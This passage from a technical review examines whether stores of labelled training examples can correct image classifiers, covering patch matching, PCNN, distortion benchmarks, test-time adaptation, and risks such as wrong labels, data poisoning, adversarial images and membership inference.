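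The patch methods scored 1.3 to 4.8 points higher than ResNet-50 on the four unusual test sets and 0.7 to 2.6 points lower on the three ordinary ones. But much of the improvement came from the vote. On Adversarial Patch, the vote alone gained 4.26 points, and patch matching added only 0.13 (EMD-Corr) or 0.56 (CHM-Corr). Across the four unusual sets, patch matching added at most 1.6 points to the vote.

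The Adversarial Patch result has the same weakness as the tests of InputReflector. The researchers designed the patch to change ResNet-50's class scores, so the test favours any method that ignores those scores. EMD-Corr gained 1.58 points on ImageNet-R and 1.27 on ImageNet-Sketch, which are fairer tests.

Patch matching hardly helped with mild blur and noise in a smaller test, which used 5,000 images with the lightest level of two distortions from ImageNet-C. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 scored 59.56 per cent and EMD-Corr 59.70, a difference of seven images. Under Gaussian blur, both patch methods and the neighbour vote scored 65.68 per cent, 22 images fewer than ResNet-50's 66.12. EMD-Corr's advantage on ImageNet-R disappeared in a sample of 5,000, so this test could also have missed a modest gain, but there is still no reason here to expect better accuracy on slightly blurred photographs.

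Patch matching was more useful when the embedding did not suit the task. With feature layers trained only on ImageNet, a neighbour vote got 54.72 per cent of the birds right and EMD-Corr got 60.29 per cent, although CHM-Corr got only 53.65 per cent. With the bird-trained layers in the table, EMD-Corr had no advantage over the vote.

The researchers also tried giving every patch the same importance, which lowered EMD-Corr's accuracy on birds from 84.98 to 79.72 per cent. When they replaced CHM-Corr's automatically chosen patches with five body parts that ornithologists use, such as the beak and tail, its accuracy fell by nearly two points. The automatic patches can lie outside the bird, so perhaps some of the useful information is in the background. Using the background might be a disadvantage when a bird appears somewhere unusual.

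### The examples or the extra network?

Nguyen and colleagues compared PCNN with both patch methods and with votes. These are the accuracies with the strongest ResNet-50 for each set of photographs. The fifth row uses the comparator's score instead of distance to choose the 20 neighbours.

| Method | Birds | Cars | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base classifier | 85.83% | 89.73% | 85.82% |
| Plain vote | 85.46% | 87.48% | 85.56% |
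| EMD-Corr | 84.98% | 87.40% | 85.57% |
| CHM-Corr | 83.27% | 85.03% | 85.59% |
| Vote using the comparator | 86.88% | 88.90% | 82.33% |
| PCNN | 88.59% | 91.06% | 86.31% |

Neither the plain vote nor patch matching beat the base classifier on any of the three sets. Voting with the comparator beat it on birds and cars but scored more than three points below it on dogs. Only PCNN, which combines the comparator with the classifier's probabilities and considers only ten classes, improved on the base classifier on all three sets.

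The retrieved images are therefore not enough without training. In another experiment on birds, the researchers kept the ten retrieved images but replaced the comparator with simpler measures, and left out the base classifier's probabilities:

| What scores the ten retrieved images | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|
| Earth mover's distance | 54.83% |
| Cosine similarity | 60.20% |
| Small trained network on fixed feature layers | 83.76% |
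| The same network, with the feature layers also trained | 87.31% |
| Full comparator | 87.72% |

The figure for cosine similarity is surprisingly low. Choosing the most similar of the ten images is nearly the same as using the single nearest neighbour, and a vote of 20 neighbours with similar features scored 85.46 per cent. Going from 20 neighbours to one would not normally lower the score by 25 points. Even if the true figure were close to the vote's, cosine similarity would still not beat the base classifier.

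Training the feature layers raised accuracy from below the base classifier's 85.83 per cent to above it. The layers that relate patches across the two images added only another 0.4 points. According to the 2022 paper that produced the base classifier, Nguyen and colleagues trained only its final layer on the bird photographs and kept its feature layers fixed, so training those layers in the ordinary way might have provided some of PCNN's gain without any retrieval.

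The exact choice of example also mattered little. Using the second or third closest image of each class instead of the closest, in both training and testing, lowered PCNN's accuracy from 88.59 per cent to 88.06 and 88.21 per cent respectively. The comparator was trained on the stored images, so it may have partly learned which class each one belongs to, in which case it works rather like a second classifier.

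The published ablations show that the trained network is necessary, but they do not settle how much the examples contribute. A direct test would be to multiply the base classifier's probabilities by those of another ordinary classifier with the same feature layers and a similar amount of training. If that did as well as PCNN, the advantage would come from combining two networks. Orhan's separately trained ResNet-20 served a similar purpose in his blur experiment. Another test would be to replace the stored examples with new photographs of the same species. If accuracy held up, the comparator would have learned to compare images rather than to recognise the stored ones.

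### Computing time

The researchers timed the methods on 1,000 images with one graphics processor. For EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, the figures cover only the reordering step.

| Method | Birds (seconds) | ImageNet (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Plain vote | 9.7 | 17.4 |
| PCNN | 64.6 | not tested |
| EMD-Corr, reordering | 1,928 | 2,219 |
| CHM-Corr, reordering | 6,921 | 10,643 |

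PCNN took about 65 milliseconds per image, roughly seven times as long as the base classifier. The comparator accounted for about 46 of those milliseconds because it runs ten times for each input. EMD-Corr needed about two seconds per image and CHM-Corr between seven and eleven. Both would be far too slow for a camera in a moving car.

A larger example store lengthens PCNN's search for neighbours but not the comparison step, which always uses ten images. Comparing the input with two images per class doubles the comparator's computation, and it raised accuracy on bird images by only 0.16 points.

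A trigger that sent only one image in five to the comparator would cut the time for 1,000 birds from 64.6 seconds to about 20, which is the classifier's 8.8 seconds plus a fifth of the 55.7 seconds for retrieval and comparison. It would also prevent the comparator from changing correct predictions to wrong ones among the other four-fifths. But a trigger that flagged only predictions with a confidence below 0.7 would have left the Ferrari labelled as an Aston Martin.

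## Do stored examples make classifiers more accurate on distorted images?

A store of training examples made almost no difference to accuracy on ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark of distorted photographs. Orhan and Lake (2019) tested this in *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition*, using a version of the cache that Orhan had introduced a year earlier. InputReflector improved accuracy far more, but its developers tested it on images they had distorted until the base classifier failed.

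### A store of 1.28 million photographs

Orhan and Lake used a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet to embed all 1.28 million training images, and stored the embeddings with their labels. They then classified every test image using the store alone, in place of the network's output layer, with no trigger for consulting the store and no check before accepting its prediction.

They tried three layers as the source of the embedding: the output layer, the layer just before it, and a slightly earlier one. They also tried a second ResNet-50, which had learned from ordinary photographs and from copies with altered textures. Texture is a poor guide to the class of such a copy, so the network has to rely more on shape. These are the mean corruption errors on ImageNet-C, where lower is better:

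| Network that computes the embeddings | Network's own answer | Store's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Shape-trained ResNet-50 | 73.5 | 73.5 |

Training on shape improved the score by 2.9 points, with or without a store. The improvement was about five points on shot noise, impulse noise and elastic distortion, and zero on zoom blur and fog. The store changed the rounded score for only one of the 15 distortions, shot noise, from 80 to 79 with the standard network.

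The matching scores are not very surprising, because Orhan and Lake report only the best of their stores, which used the network's 1,000 class probabilities as the embedding. If the network classifies a foggy car as a truck, this store retrieves training images that the network also classifies as trucks. Most of them are trucks, so the store usually gives the same wrong label. The experiment therefore shows that replacing the output layer with a store didn't help, but averaging the two or correcting only uncertain predictions might still have improved accuracy.

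The store did help against some adversarial examples. In these results, the embedding comes from the earliest of the three layers, and no pixel changes by more than 6 per cent of the image's largest pixel value.

| | Clean images | Attack on the network | Attack on a different network | Attack on network and store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.8% | 0.0% | 67.8% | – |
| Its store | 64.1% | 17.0% | 55.2% | 0.1% |
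| Shape-trained network | 76.6% | 0.0% | 69.9% | – |
| Its store | 69.5% | 33.6% | 63.2% | 0.1% |

When an attack targeted only the network, the standard store was 17.0 per cent accurate and the shape-trained store was 33.6 per cent accurate. But both stores were less accurate than their networks on clean images and under an attack designed for a different network. The stores were useless against an attacker who knew what they contained.

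Orhan and Lake attribute the contrast with ImageNet-C to the size of the changes. Their strongest attack changed pixels by up to 10 per cent, while even the mildest ImageNet-C distortions averaged about 100 per cent on the same scale. That scale measures only the most altered pixel, so it probably exaggerates the difference for noise and snow. Orhan earlier found that a store makes the classifier's answer less sensitive to tiny changes in the image, but this may not help with large ones. Orhan and Lake conjecture that no method acting only at test time can cope with distortions this large, and that the network must learn better features first.

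### Why the network and its neighbours fail together

Suppose one number in the embedding separates cars from trucks. The stored cars lie around 2, the stored trucks lie around 6, and the classifier labels anything above 4 a truck. Fog adds 3 to this number, so a foggy car lands at 5 and the classifier calls it a truck. Its nearest stored examples are also trucks, so they don't correct the mistake.

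The network and the neighbours could be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. If each were right on 400 of 1,000 foggy images and their errors were unrelated, the neighbours would be right on about 240 of the network's 600 mistakes and wrong on about 240 of its 400 right answers. Replacing every answer would gain nothing, but a good trigger could pick out many of the 240 mistakes that the neighbours would correct. If both were wrong on the same 600 images, the neighbours couldn't correct any of them. The published ImageNet-C scores don't break errors down by image, but a store built on the network's own class probabilities probably makes nearly the same mistakes as the network.

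*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) provides more direct evidence that distortions move embeddings. It examined two large *encoders*, networks that compute embeddings for other programs to use. Their accuracy fell more under distortions that moved the embeddings further. Defocus blur moved the embeddings furthest and caused the largest drop. Glass blur lowered the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP, one of the two encoders, by 9.4 per cent. Neither classifier used neighbours, but a neighbour search would start from the same displaced embeddings.

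Distortion does not always move an image's embedding far. In a test on 100 photographs, *Align & Invert* (2025) found that embeddings from DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, stayed close to those of the clean images under blur and reduced resolution. But the test measured average similarity between patches, and the nearest neighbour can change even when the image barely does. *Lost in Translation* (2024) shows DINOv2 retrieving a different training image after a one-pixel shift, though in one of its examples the retrieved images still show birds similar to the redshank in the input. Such changes are a bigger problem for a method that copies the closest example's label than for one that takes a vote among several neighbours.

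One remedy is to distort the labelled examples as well. In the fog example, foggy copies of the stored cars would lie around 5, where the foggy input lands. *Robust Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, 2026) does something similar for a program that sorts unlabelled images into known and new classes. The method compares noise, sharpness and other simple statistics of the suspect images with those of artificially distorted labelled images. It then applies the best-matching distortion to the labelled images and trains the network on the results. Across five datasets, this recovered between 43 and 96 per cent of the accuracy that an existing method lost to distorted images. But Wang retrains the network, so the result doesn't show that adding distorted copies to a store would be enough.

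### Networks that learn to name a training image

*Provenance Networks* (Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis, 2025), from the chip company BrainChip, builds retrieval into the network itself. An ordinary classifier for the handwritten digits of MNIST has ten outputs, one for each digit. The paper's single-branch network has 60,000, one for each training image. It picks out a training image, and that image's label serves as the prediction.

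A network trained only to recognise each image by its number may learn little about what the images of a class have in common. The researchers therefore change some of the training targets. If i is the number of the training image, the target t is

$$t=\begin{cases} i & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha\\ \text{a random other image of the same class} & \text{with probability } \alpha .\end{cases}$$

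Suppose image 417 shows a 7. With α = 0.3, the correct answer for it is 417 about 70 per cent of the time and the number of another image of a 7 the rest of the time. With α = 0, the network only memorises. With α = 1, it never learns to give the image's own number, which amounts to ordinary classification.

The next table gives classification accuracy on undistorted test images. The last column is for the researchers' two versions of a network with two branches, one that predicts a class as usual and one that predicts a training image. The accuracies in that column are for the class branch.

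| Test set | Single branch, α = 0 | Single branch, α = 0.5 | Two branches, class output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 84.6% | 98.8% | 99.1–99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 76.6% | 90.3% | 92.7–96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30.3% | 65.1% | 75.7–83.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.0% | 17.0% | 37.1–38.2% |
| Stanford Dogs | 8.4% | 9.3% | 65.5–82.6% |

Kayyam and colleagues made little effort to optimise accuracy, so none of these figures is a record. Still, the single branch is far behind in accuracy on the colour photographs, even with half of the targets mixed. It is also large, with about 129 million weights in the MNIST version, 123 million of them in the output layer.

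For distorted images, they tested this single-branch network against a separately trained ordinary network, using MNIST digits with eight kinds of distortion, some at two strengths. At intermediate values of α, the single-branch network was more accurate on partly covered, shifted and blurred digits. They claim no such advantage for noise, rotation or changes of scale. They repeated the tests on Fashion-MNIST but drew no separate conclusion.

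It is hard to know how much weight to give these wins because the researchers published the results only as curves. The best setting is also unclear, because the text recommends 20 to 30 per cent memorising, which means an α of 0.7 to 0.8, but a caption gives 20 to 30 per cent as the value of α itself. Each value of α had its own test set. With 14 distorted conditions and several values of α, some wins could be due to chance.

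The ordinary network was not trained on distorted images either. The researchers avoided extensive augmentation because each training image needs its own number. A small network trained on shifted and blurred digits might well have done better than both. The single branch's results on undistorted CIFAR images give little reason to expect its MNIST wins to carry over to photographs.

The two-branch design keeps an accurate class output, but one version of it cannot correct predictions. That version predicts a class and then searches for a training image only within that class, so the example always supports the prediction. In the other version, the second branch searches all the training images, so its example can come from a different class. With the largest network on undistorted MNIST digits, this branch retrieved an image of the right class up to 86.9 per cent of the time, while the class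 branch was right 99.3 per cent of the time. An operator who always followed the retrieved example would introduce many more errors than they corrected.

### Gains from the encoder and gains from retrieval

Neighbour votes become more accurate as encoders improve, and encoders have improved a great deal since 2019. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) found that a neighbour vote using the best embeddings matched the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a standard supervised classifier, on undistorted ImageNet photographs, though stronger supervised classifiers were still more accurate.

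Some of the improvement carries over to distorted images. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the best ImageNet-C accuracy of the encoders it compares, but the test did not involve retrieval. It used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the fixed embeddings. The way an encoder learns also matters. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025), which also uses linear probes, measures how much accuracy falls between the mildest and the most severe distortions. The average fall was 25.1 per cent for MAE, which learns by filling in missing parts of images. It was 10.5 per cent for DINO and 12.4 per cent for BYOL, which learn to give altered copies of an image similar embeddings.

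To measure the effect of retrieval alone, researchers have to keep the encoder fixed and change only the classification method used on top of it. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* allows this comparison for DINOv2. None of the paper's test sets has artificial blur or noise, but all except ImageNet-ReaL contain new or unusual images. ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected set of ordinary photographs.

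| Test set | Linear probe | Vote, ImageNet store | Vote, larger store | ImageNet store, read by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 71.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% | 68.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.4% | 62.8% | 73.7% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.3% | 61.5% | 68.0% | 72.5% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 78.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet-ReaL | 89.5% | 87.1% | 88.2% | 89.9% |

With the ImageNet store, the vote beat the linear probe by 2.2 points on sketches but lost by 2.4 to 12.5 points on the other sets. If the vote were compared with an old ResNet-50 instead, much of any apparent gain from retrieval would therefore come from DINOv2.

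A larger store improved accuracy on every set, most of all on the artworks and other renditions in ImageNet-R. It drew on up to three billion images labeled by a very large classifier called ViT-22B, so part of the vote's gain may come from what that classifier had learned. The vote was still less accurate than the linear probe on every set except the sketches.

For the last column, the researchers instead gave the input's 50 nearest neighbours and their labels to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that takes images and text, and asked it for the class. This beat the linear probe on three of the five sets. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the neighbours raised Gemini's accuracy from 69.6 to 88.5 per cent. They also narrow 1,000 possible classes to a few likely ones, much as PCNN's top ten does, so a test of Gemini with only a short list of classes would show how much the example images add.

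### Moving the store to match the distortion

If fog moves all embeddings in roughly the same direction, a system could move its stored data to match. *Adapting Without Gradients* (Khazem and Mohamed Serouis, 2026) does this with a method called CASTER, which stores the average embedding of each class and how widely the class spreads around it, rather than individual examples. On undistorted images, such summaries beat a neighbour vote on the same embeddings in 27 of 28 comparisons.

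In the fog example, CASTER would store 2 for cars and 6 for trucks, with an overall average of 4. A batch of foggy images has an average of 7, so the method adds 3 to both stored values. The foggy car at 5 now matches the cars. With more than one dimension, the new average for class c is

$$\tilde\mu_c=A\mu_c+b ,$$

where A adjusts the spread, b adjusts the position, and both are the same for every class. CASTER estimates them from a batch of unlabelled images, so it can't handle a single photograph on its own. It also needs a reasonable mix of classes. A batch of trucks in clear weather has an average of 6, which looks like a shift of 2. The stored values would move to 4 and 8, leaving a truck at 6 halfway between the two classes.

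Khazem and Mohamed Serouis tested 19 distortions at all five severities. The table gives the average accuracy for two ResNets and for four newer networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, ResNets | CIFAR-10-C, newer | CIFAR-100-C, ResNets | CIFAR-100-C, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base classifier | 72.0% | 86.7% | 48.4% | 65.1% |
| Class summaries, not moved | 71.8% | 86.3% | 35.4% | 57.4% |
| CASTER | 85.7% | 87.4% | 63.4% | 68.1% |
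| Tent | 85.7% | 86.7% | 62.9% | 65.1% |
| T3A | 66.5% | 86.7% | 18.6% | 63.0% |

Summaries of the clean training data were no more accurate than the base classifier, and on CIFAR-100-C they were much worse. With CASTER's adjustment, accuracy for the ResNets was 14 points higher on CIFAR-10-C and 28 points higher on CIFAR-100-C. CASTER keeps the base classifier's answers when an acceptance check fails, so some of the predictions behind these figures don't use the adjusted summaries. The difference is still good evidence that much of the displacement is shared by the whole batch. It also suggests that the conjecture about test-time methods was too broad.

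The stored data account for only part of the improvement, though. Tent, which keeps no training data and instead adjusts the layers that rescale a network's internal signals, did about as well as CASTER on the ResNets. Tent had nothing to adjust in the newer networks, where CASTER gained 0.7 points on CIFAR-10-C and 3.0 on CIFAR-100-C.

On ImageNet-C, moving the summaries lowered accuracy by 21.2 points. Each batch had 64 images for 1,000 classes, too few to represent them all. The acceptance check rejected every batch, which prevented the loss but left accuracy the same as the base classifier's.

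T3A, the last method in the table, builds its class averages from the network's confident predictions on the new images. For the ResNets on CIFAR-100-C, this cut accuracy from 48.4 to 18.6 per cent. The method in *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026) can store confident predictions alongside labelled training examples, which it keeps permanently. If it has no labelled examples, it stores only confident predictions.

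Some methods keep a memory of recent test images and use them to update the network. *One Pool Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a better-organised memory reduced the errors of three existing methods by an average of 2.96 per cent, and *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) compares rules for choosing which images to keep. These results provide little evidence about whether the labels of stored training examples can correct a network that stays fixed.

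### What a fair test needs

A fair test includes distortions that were not used in training or tuning. *BIRD* (2025) trains its teacher networks on the standard ImageNet-C distortions and tests the student networks on four others: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation changes. Speckle noise resembles the kinds of noise in the standard set, so holding out a whole group, such as every kind of blur, would be a stricter test.

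This matters because preparing for one distortion may not help with another, a point from earlier research that Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) cite in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*. They train an encoder to give a distorted image the same embedding as its clean original, which directly addresses the displacement problem. But each encoder learns only one distortion, and their main test uses the same distortion at the same strength as in training, so it doesn't measure how well an encoder trained on fog would handle motion blur.

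Tests also need a common scale for the severity of distortion. The researchers chose their own strengths for the provenance tests, and even on a standard benchmark, results at a single level can mislead. *One Pool Is Not Enough* uses only severity 5, at which the unadapted network misclassifies 82.0 per cent of ImageNet-C images. That leaves few correct predictions that a correction could make wrong, so a fair test would report results at all five levels and on clean images.

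The comparison should include a classifier retrained with augmentation, since InputReflector did no better overall than retraining on blurred images. AugMix, which combines several random alterations of each training image, is a suitable method. If the correction uses a new encoder, the test should also include an ordinary output layer on that encoder, so that a gain from the encoder isn't mistaken for a gain from retrieval. All the methods should be tested on the same images in the same batches, as in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), which compares three ways of adapting a network with the unadapted original.

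ImageNet-C consists of distorted copies of ImageNet's validation images. If an operator adds those validation images to the store, a foggy test image may retrieve its own clean original, making the correction look far better than it would on a new photograph.

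## What can go wrong when a correction rests on stored examples?

Benchmark collections have mostly accurate labels, a known origin and examples of every class in the test. An operator who keeps an example store for years can't count on any of these. A wrong label, a planted image or a missing class can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The store may also expose private photographs, and it can take up far more space than the classifier it corrects.

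### Wrong labels

InputReflector copies the label of the closest training image, so a single mislabelled image is enough to produce a wrong answer. A vote lowers this risk if labelling errors are independent. Suppose the k nearest neighbours all show the same class as the input, k is odd, and each label is wrong with probability ε. In the worst case, all the wrong labels name the same class, and the vote fails whenever they are in the majority:

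$$P(\text{vote wrong})=\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{j}\,\varepsilon^{j}(1-\varepsilon)^{k-j}.$$

| Share of wrong labels | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 3.3% |

Real labelling errors often come in clusters. Suppose someone labelled every frame of a video of a delivery van "truck", and those frames make up 5 per cent of the stored vans. A new photograph of the same van would retrieve five of those frames, and all five would vote for "truck". If all the wrong labels come in blocks like this, each much larger than k, the number of neighbours that vote, the risk of a wrong vote on a van stays near 5 per cent whatever the value of k. Requiring the neighbours to agree before accepting a correction doesn't help, because they all have the same wrong label.

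Near-copies easily get into a store of examples, as happened with NASA's trail images. Machine labelling can also produce clusters of mislabelled images, since a classifier that mislabels one image will probably mislabel similar ones.

In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues tested a way to find unreliable stored examples. They retrieved the neighbours of every ImageNet training image among the other training images, then counted how often each neighbour contributed to a wrong decision. Removing the 26,257 images (about 2 per cent of the store) that had done so at least 128 times raised validation accuracy from 83.6 to 83.7 per cent.

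Keeping every image but reducing the weight of unreliable ones worked better. If an image had contributed to v wrong decisions, with v at least 1, the researchers multiplied its weight by

$$\gamma=\frac{1.75}{1+v}.$$

An image with one wrong decision keeps 88 per cent of its weight, and an image with ten keeps 16 per cent. This weighting raised accuracy to 84.1 per cent, a gain of about 250 correct answers in 50,000. The researchers chose the best k for each method on the same validation images they used to measure accuracy, so all three figures are slightly inflated.

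The count doesn't distinguish a mislabelled image from a correctly labelled one that lies close to another class. It would also miss many of the mislabelled frames in the van video. For each frame, the other frames are also labelled "truck", so their vote matches the frame's own wrong label and the procedure records the decision as correct. The error could show up only if there were correctly labelled vans nearby.

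Another remedy is to use a different store. Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025), in *COMIX*, classify an image by matching its parts to parts of training images. They point out that a trusted or private collection can replace the training images without changing the method, and suggest this for medical images and for training data with unreliable labels. A few thousand carefully checked images might be a better store than a million unchecked ones. But if the network learned from the unchecked images, their wrong labels may still have shaped the embedding.

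### Planted examples

An attacker can also change a classifier's answers through *data poisoning*, which means adding, altering or removing training examples. A *backdoor attack* is a form of data poisoning that causes errors only on inputs with a particular mark.

*Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) shows that a neighbour vote already provides some provable guarantees of protection. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these guarantees were stronger than those of the best certified defences of the time, which train many classifiers on different parts of the data and combine their votes.

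A simple count shows where the protection comes from. Let the winning class have a votes and the runner-up b. One planted example can at most push out a neighbour from the winning class and add a vote for the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by no more than two. The answer is therefore safe against e planted examples if

$$e<\frac{a-b}{2}.$$

If 15 neighbours split 13 to 2, and five planted examples replaced five of the majority, the original answer would still lead 8 to 7. A sixth could change the answer. With only one neighbour, a single planted example is enough.

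This limit depends on the votes, not on the size of the store. Six planted images could decide an answer in a store of 1.28 million, where nobody is likely to notice them. The limit also assumes a fixed embedding. If the network was trained on the planted images too, they may have changed the embedding, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Earlier checks could prove that some predictions were safe from tampering with the training set, but left the rest undecided. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) presents a method that reached a definite answer for most test inputs. It first rules out as many cases as it can with a quick approximate analysis, then searches for actual changes to the training set that would alter the prediction. A prediction that passes is safe from the assumed amount of tampering, but it may still be wrong for other reasons.

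If an attacker can tamper only with the stored examples, the damage is limited to the predictions that the trigger flags as uncertain. The operator can reduce the risk further by controlling who may add examples and recording where each one came from.

### Manipulated images

An attacker without access to the store can still alter the image that the classifier receives. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, hoped that neighbours would expose such adversarial examples. Their classifier, deep kNN, retrieves neighbours at every layer of the network and counts how many have a label other than the predicted one. The prediction's *credibility* is the share of held-out labelled images that have at least as many neighbours with labels different from their own. If 30 out of 750 held-out images do, the credibility is 0.04.

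Papernot and McDaniel reported that known attacks produced images with low credibility. They also found that attacks designed for deep kNN often had to change what the image showed before the prediction changed.

A stronger attack removed much of this robustness. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) rebuilt the classifier for MNIST digits, and it classified 98.83 per cent of clean images correctly. The attacker knew the network and the stored examples, and could change each pixel by up to a fifth of the range from black to white. The attack from the 2018 paper left accuracy at 88.91 per cent. Sitawarin and Wagner's attack reduced it to 17.44 per cent, and to zero when each pixel could change by up to three-tenths of the range.

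Rejecting every prediction with a credibility below 0.1 caught many of these images but lowered accuracy on clean digits to 91.15 per cent. It still let through 28 per cent of the manipulated images at the smaller pixel limit and 43 per cent at the larger one. The attack was not designed to produce high credibility, so an attack that was might get more images through. Sitawarin and Wagner still considered credibility a better warning than the network's class probabilities.

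Sitawarin and Wagner also proposed a defence, in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), which takes neighbours from a single layer. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020), they tested it along with several others, measuring how large a change was needed to fool each classifier on 100 MNIST digits that it had classified correctly. The size of a change is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, so turning eight pixels from black to white counts as 2.83. Larger figures mean a more robust classifier. The last column is for networks whose training data included adversarial examples.

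| Classifier | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.40 | 2.83 |
| Deep kNN | 1.75 | 2.46 |
| Neighbours from one layer | 1.52 | 2.30 |
| Neighbours from combined layers | 1.26 | 2.40 |

Using neighbours made an ordinary network somewhat more robust in two of the three cases, but none of the combinations matched an adversarially trained network without neighbours. The researchers used a different attack on the two networks without neighbours, so small differences from their results mean little.

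A defence tested against only one attack may well fail against the next. Their earlier attack had made the single-layer defence look stronger. With that defence added to the adversarially trained network, the attack needed an average change of 2.93, slightly more than the 2.83 for the network alone. The stronger attack needed only 2.30. *AdvKnn* (2019) presents another attack on nearest-neighbour and deep kNN classifiers.

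Part of the original claim held up better. The 2020 attack needed an average change of 4.03, which people could clearly see, to fool deep kNN with the highest possible credibility. Sitawarin and Wagner conclude that credibility may be a good filter on MNIST, though a better attack could prove them wrong. They draw no conclusion for ImageNet.

Newer embeddings can have the same weakness. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) shows how small manipulations affect the images that three models retrieve from a collection of everyday photographs. In the published examples, only a version of CLIP trained to resist such manipulation still retrieved images of the right subject. Anyone who checked the other two models' neighbours would see misleading evidence.

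Distances can still add a little protection to a network that is already robust. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the output layers of four adversarially trained ImageNet networks with a rule based on distances to class averages. Accuracy under attack rose by 1.5 to 2.7 points on a sample of 5,000 images. The averages came partly from the training data and partly from the original output layer's predictions on the current batch. On one of the networks, plain distances to class averages lowered accuracy under attack from the output layer's 58.3 per cent to 55.1 per cent.

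Wang also warns that standard attacks can make this kind of defence look stronger than it is. These attacks follow gradual changes in the output, but the output of his rule can change abruptly when a prediction switches class. Neighbour votes can also change abruptly. He therefore attacked smoother stand-ins for the classifier and tested the resulting images on the real one. Any claim that a correction resists manipulation needs a similar test, and the evidence so far doesn't justify using these corrections as a security measure.

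### Rare, missing and outdated examples

A class with few stored examples can lose the vote even when retrieval works perfectly. Suppose the store contains five ambulances, and all five are the closest neighbours of a new ambulance. With k = 15, the other ten neighbours must be other vehicles. If they are all vans, "van" wins ten votes to five. An acceptance check that requires 60 per cent of the votes could never approve "ambulance", because it would need nine ambulances among the 15 neighbours and the store has only five.

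Weighting neighbours by rank helps here. Geirhos and colleagues give each neighbour a weight of 1/(2 + rank). The five ambulances then have a total weight of 1.09, and the ten vans have 0.85, so "ambulance" wins.

If the store has no ambulances, the method must give an ambulance image some other label or reject the neighbours. A large distance to the neighbours can be a sign that the class is missing. Geirhos and colleagues found that images from 64 classes not in ImageNet were, on average, clearly farther from their neighbours than ImageNet photographs were.

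The researchers then added labelled examples of the 64 classes to the store. Without any training, the vote correctly labelled about 87 per cent of new images from those classes, and accuracy on ImageNet changed by no more than 0.04 points. A correction could therefore return labels that the base classifier does not have, whereas PCNN only re-ranks the base classifier's own classes. A trigger based on uncertainty may still keep the store from helping, for example if the classifier confidently calls every ambulance a van.

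In another experiment, Geirhos and colleagues simulated the discovery of new species. They stored 50 photographs of each of 9,999 species and gradually added photographs of one more species. Before they added any, the method already put 35.2 per cent of images of that species in the right genus. The first five to ten photographs considerably improved species-level accuracy. Collecting ten photographs of a rare class may therefore be worthwhile even if ten are too few to retrain a network.

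Stored examples also go out of date. Cars and phones change shape, and a city may repaint its buses. The operator can add photographs of the repainted buses straight away, but should also consider removing the old photographs, which could support the wrong label if another company now uses the old colours.

New examples help only if the embedding still separates the classes. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a large change in conditions may require a new embedding network. Heavy fog, for example, can cause errors in both the classifier's prediction and the neighbours retrieved to correct it. After replacing the network, the operator has to recompute every stored embedding, which would take about 21 minutes for ImageNet's training set at 1,000 images a second. This requires the original images, so an operator who kept only their embeddings would have to collect a new store.

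### Privacy

A system that shows its retrieved examples may show one person's photograph to another. This might be harmless for pictures of trucks but not for medical images or photographs taken inside people's homes. The operator can hide the images and return only a label, but the labels may still reveal whose images are stored.

*Membership inference* is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's output differs between records it trained on and records it has never seen. They showed that classifiers trained through commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's can be vulnerable. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, so finding out that someone's record was in it would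 reveal that they had been a patient.

A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps its training records, so its output can reveal whether a particular record is among them. If someone submits a photograph that is already stored, its nearest neighbour is the stored copy, at distance 0. If nine other neighbours lie at distance 1, a softmax with a temperature of 0.1 gives the copy 99.96 per cent of the weight. The system then returns the copy's label with near certainty, even if the other nine have a different label. If the system also reports distances, the zero reveals the match directly.

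*Towards Measuring Membership Privacy* (2017) supports this concern in theory. It identifies a property called training stability as important for membership privacy, and proves that naive Bayes classifiers and random decision trees have it but k-nearest-neighbour classifiers do not. The proof doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed against a store of images.

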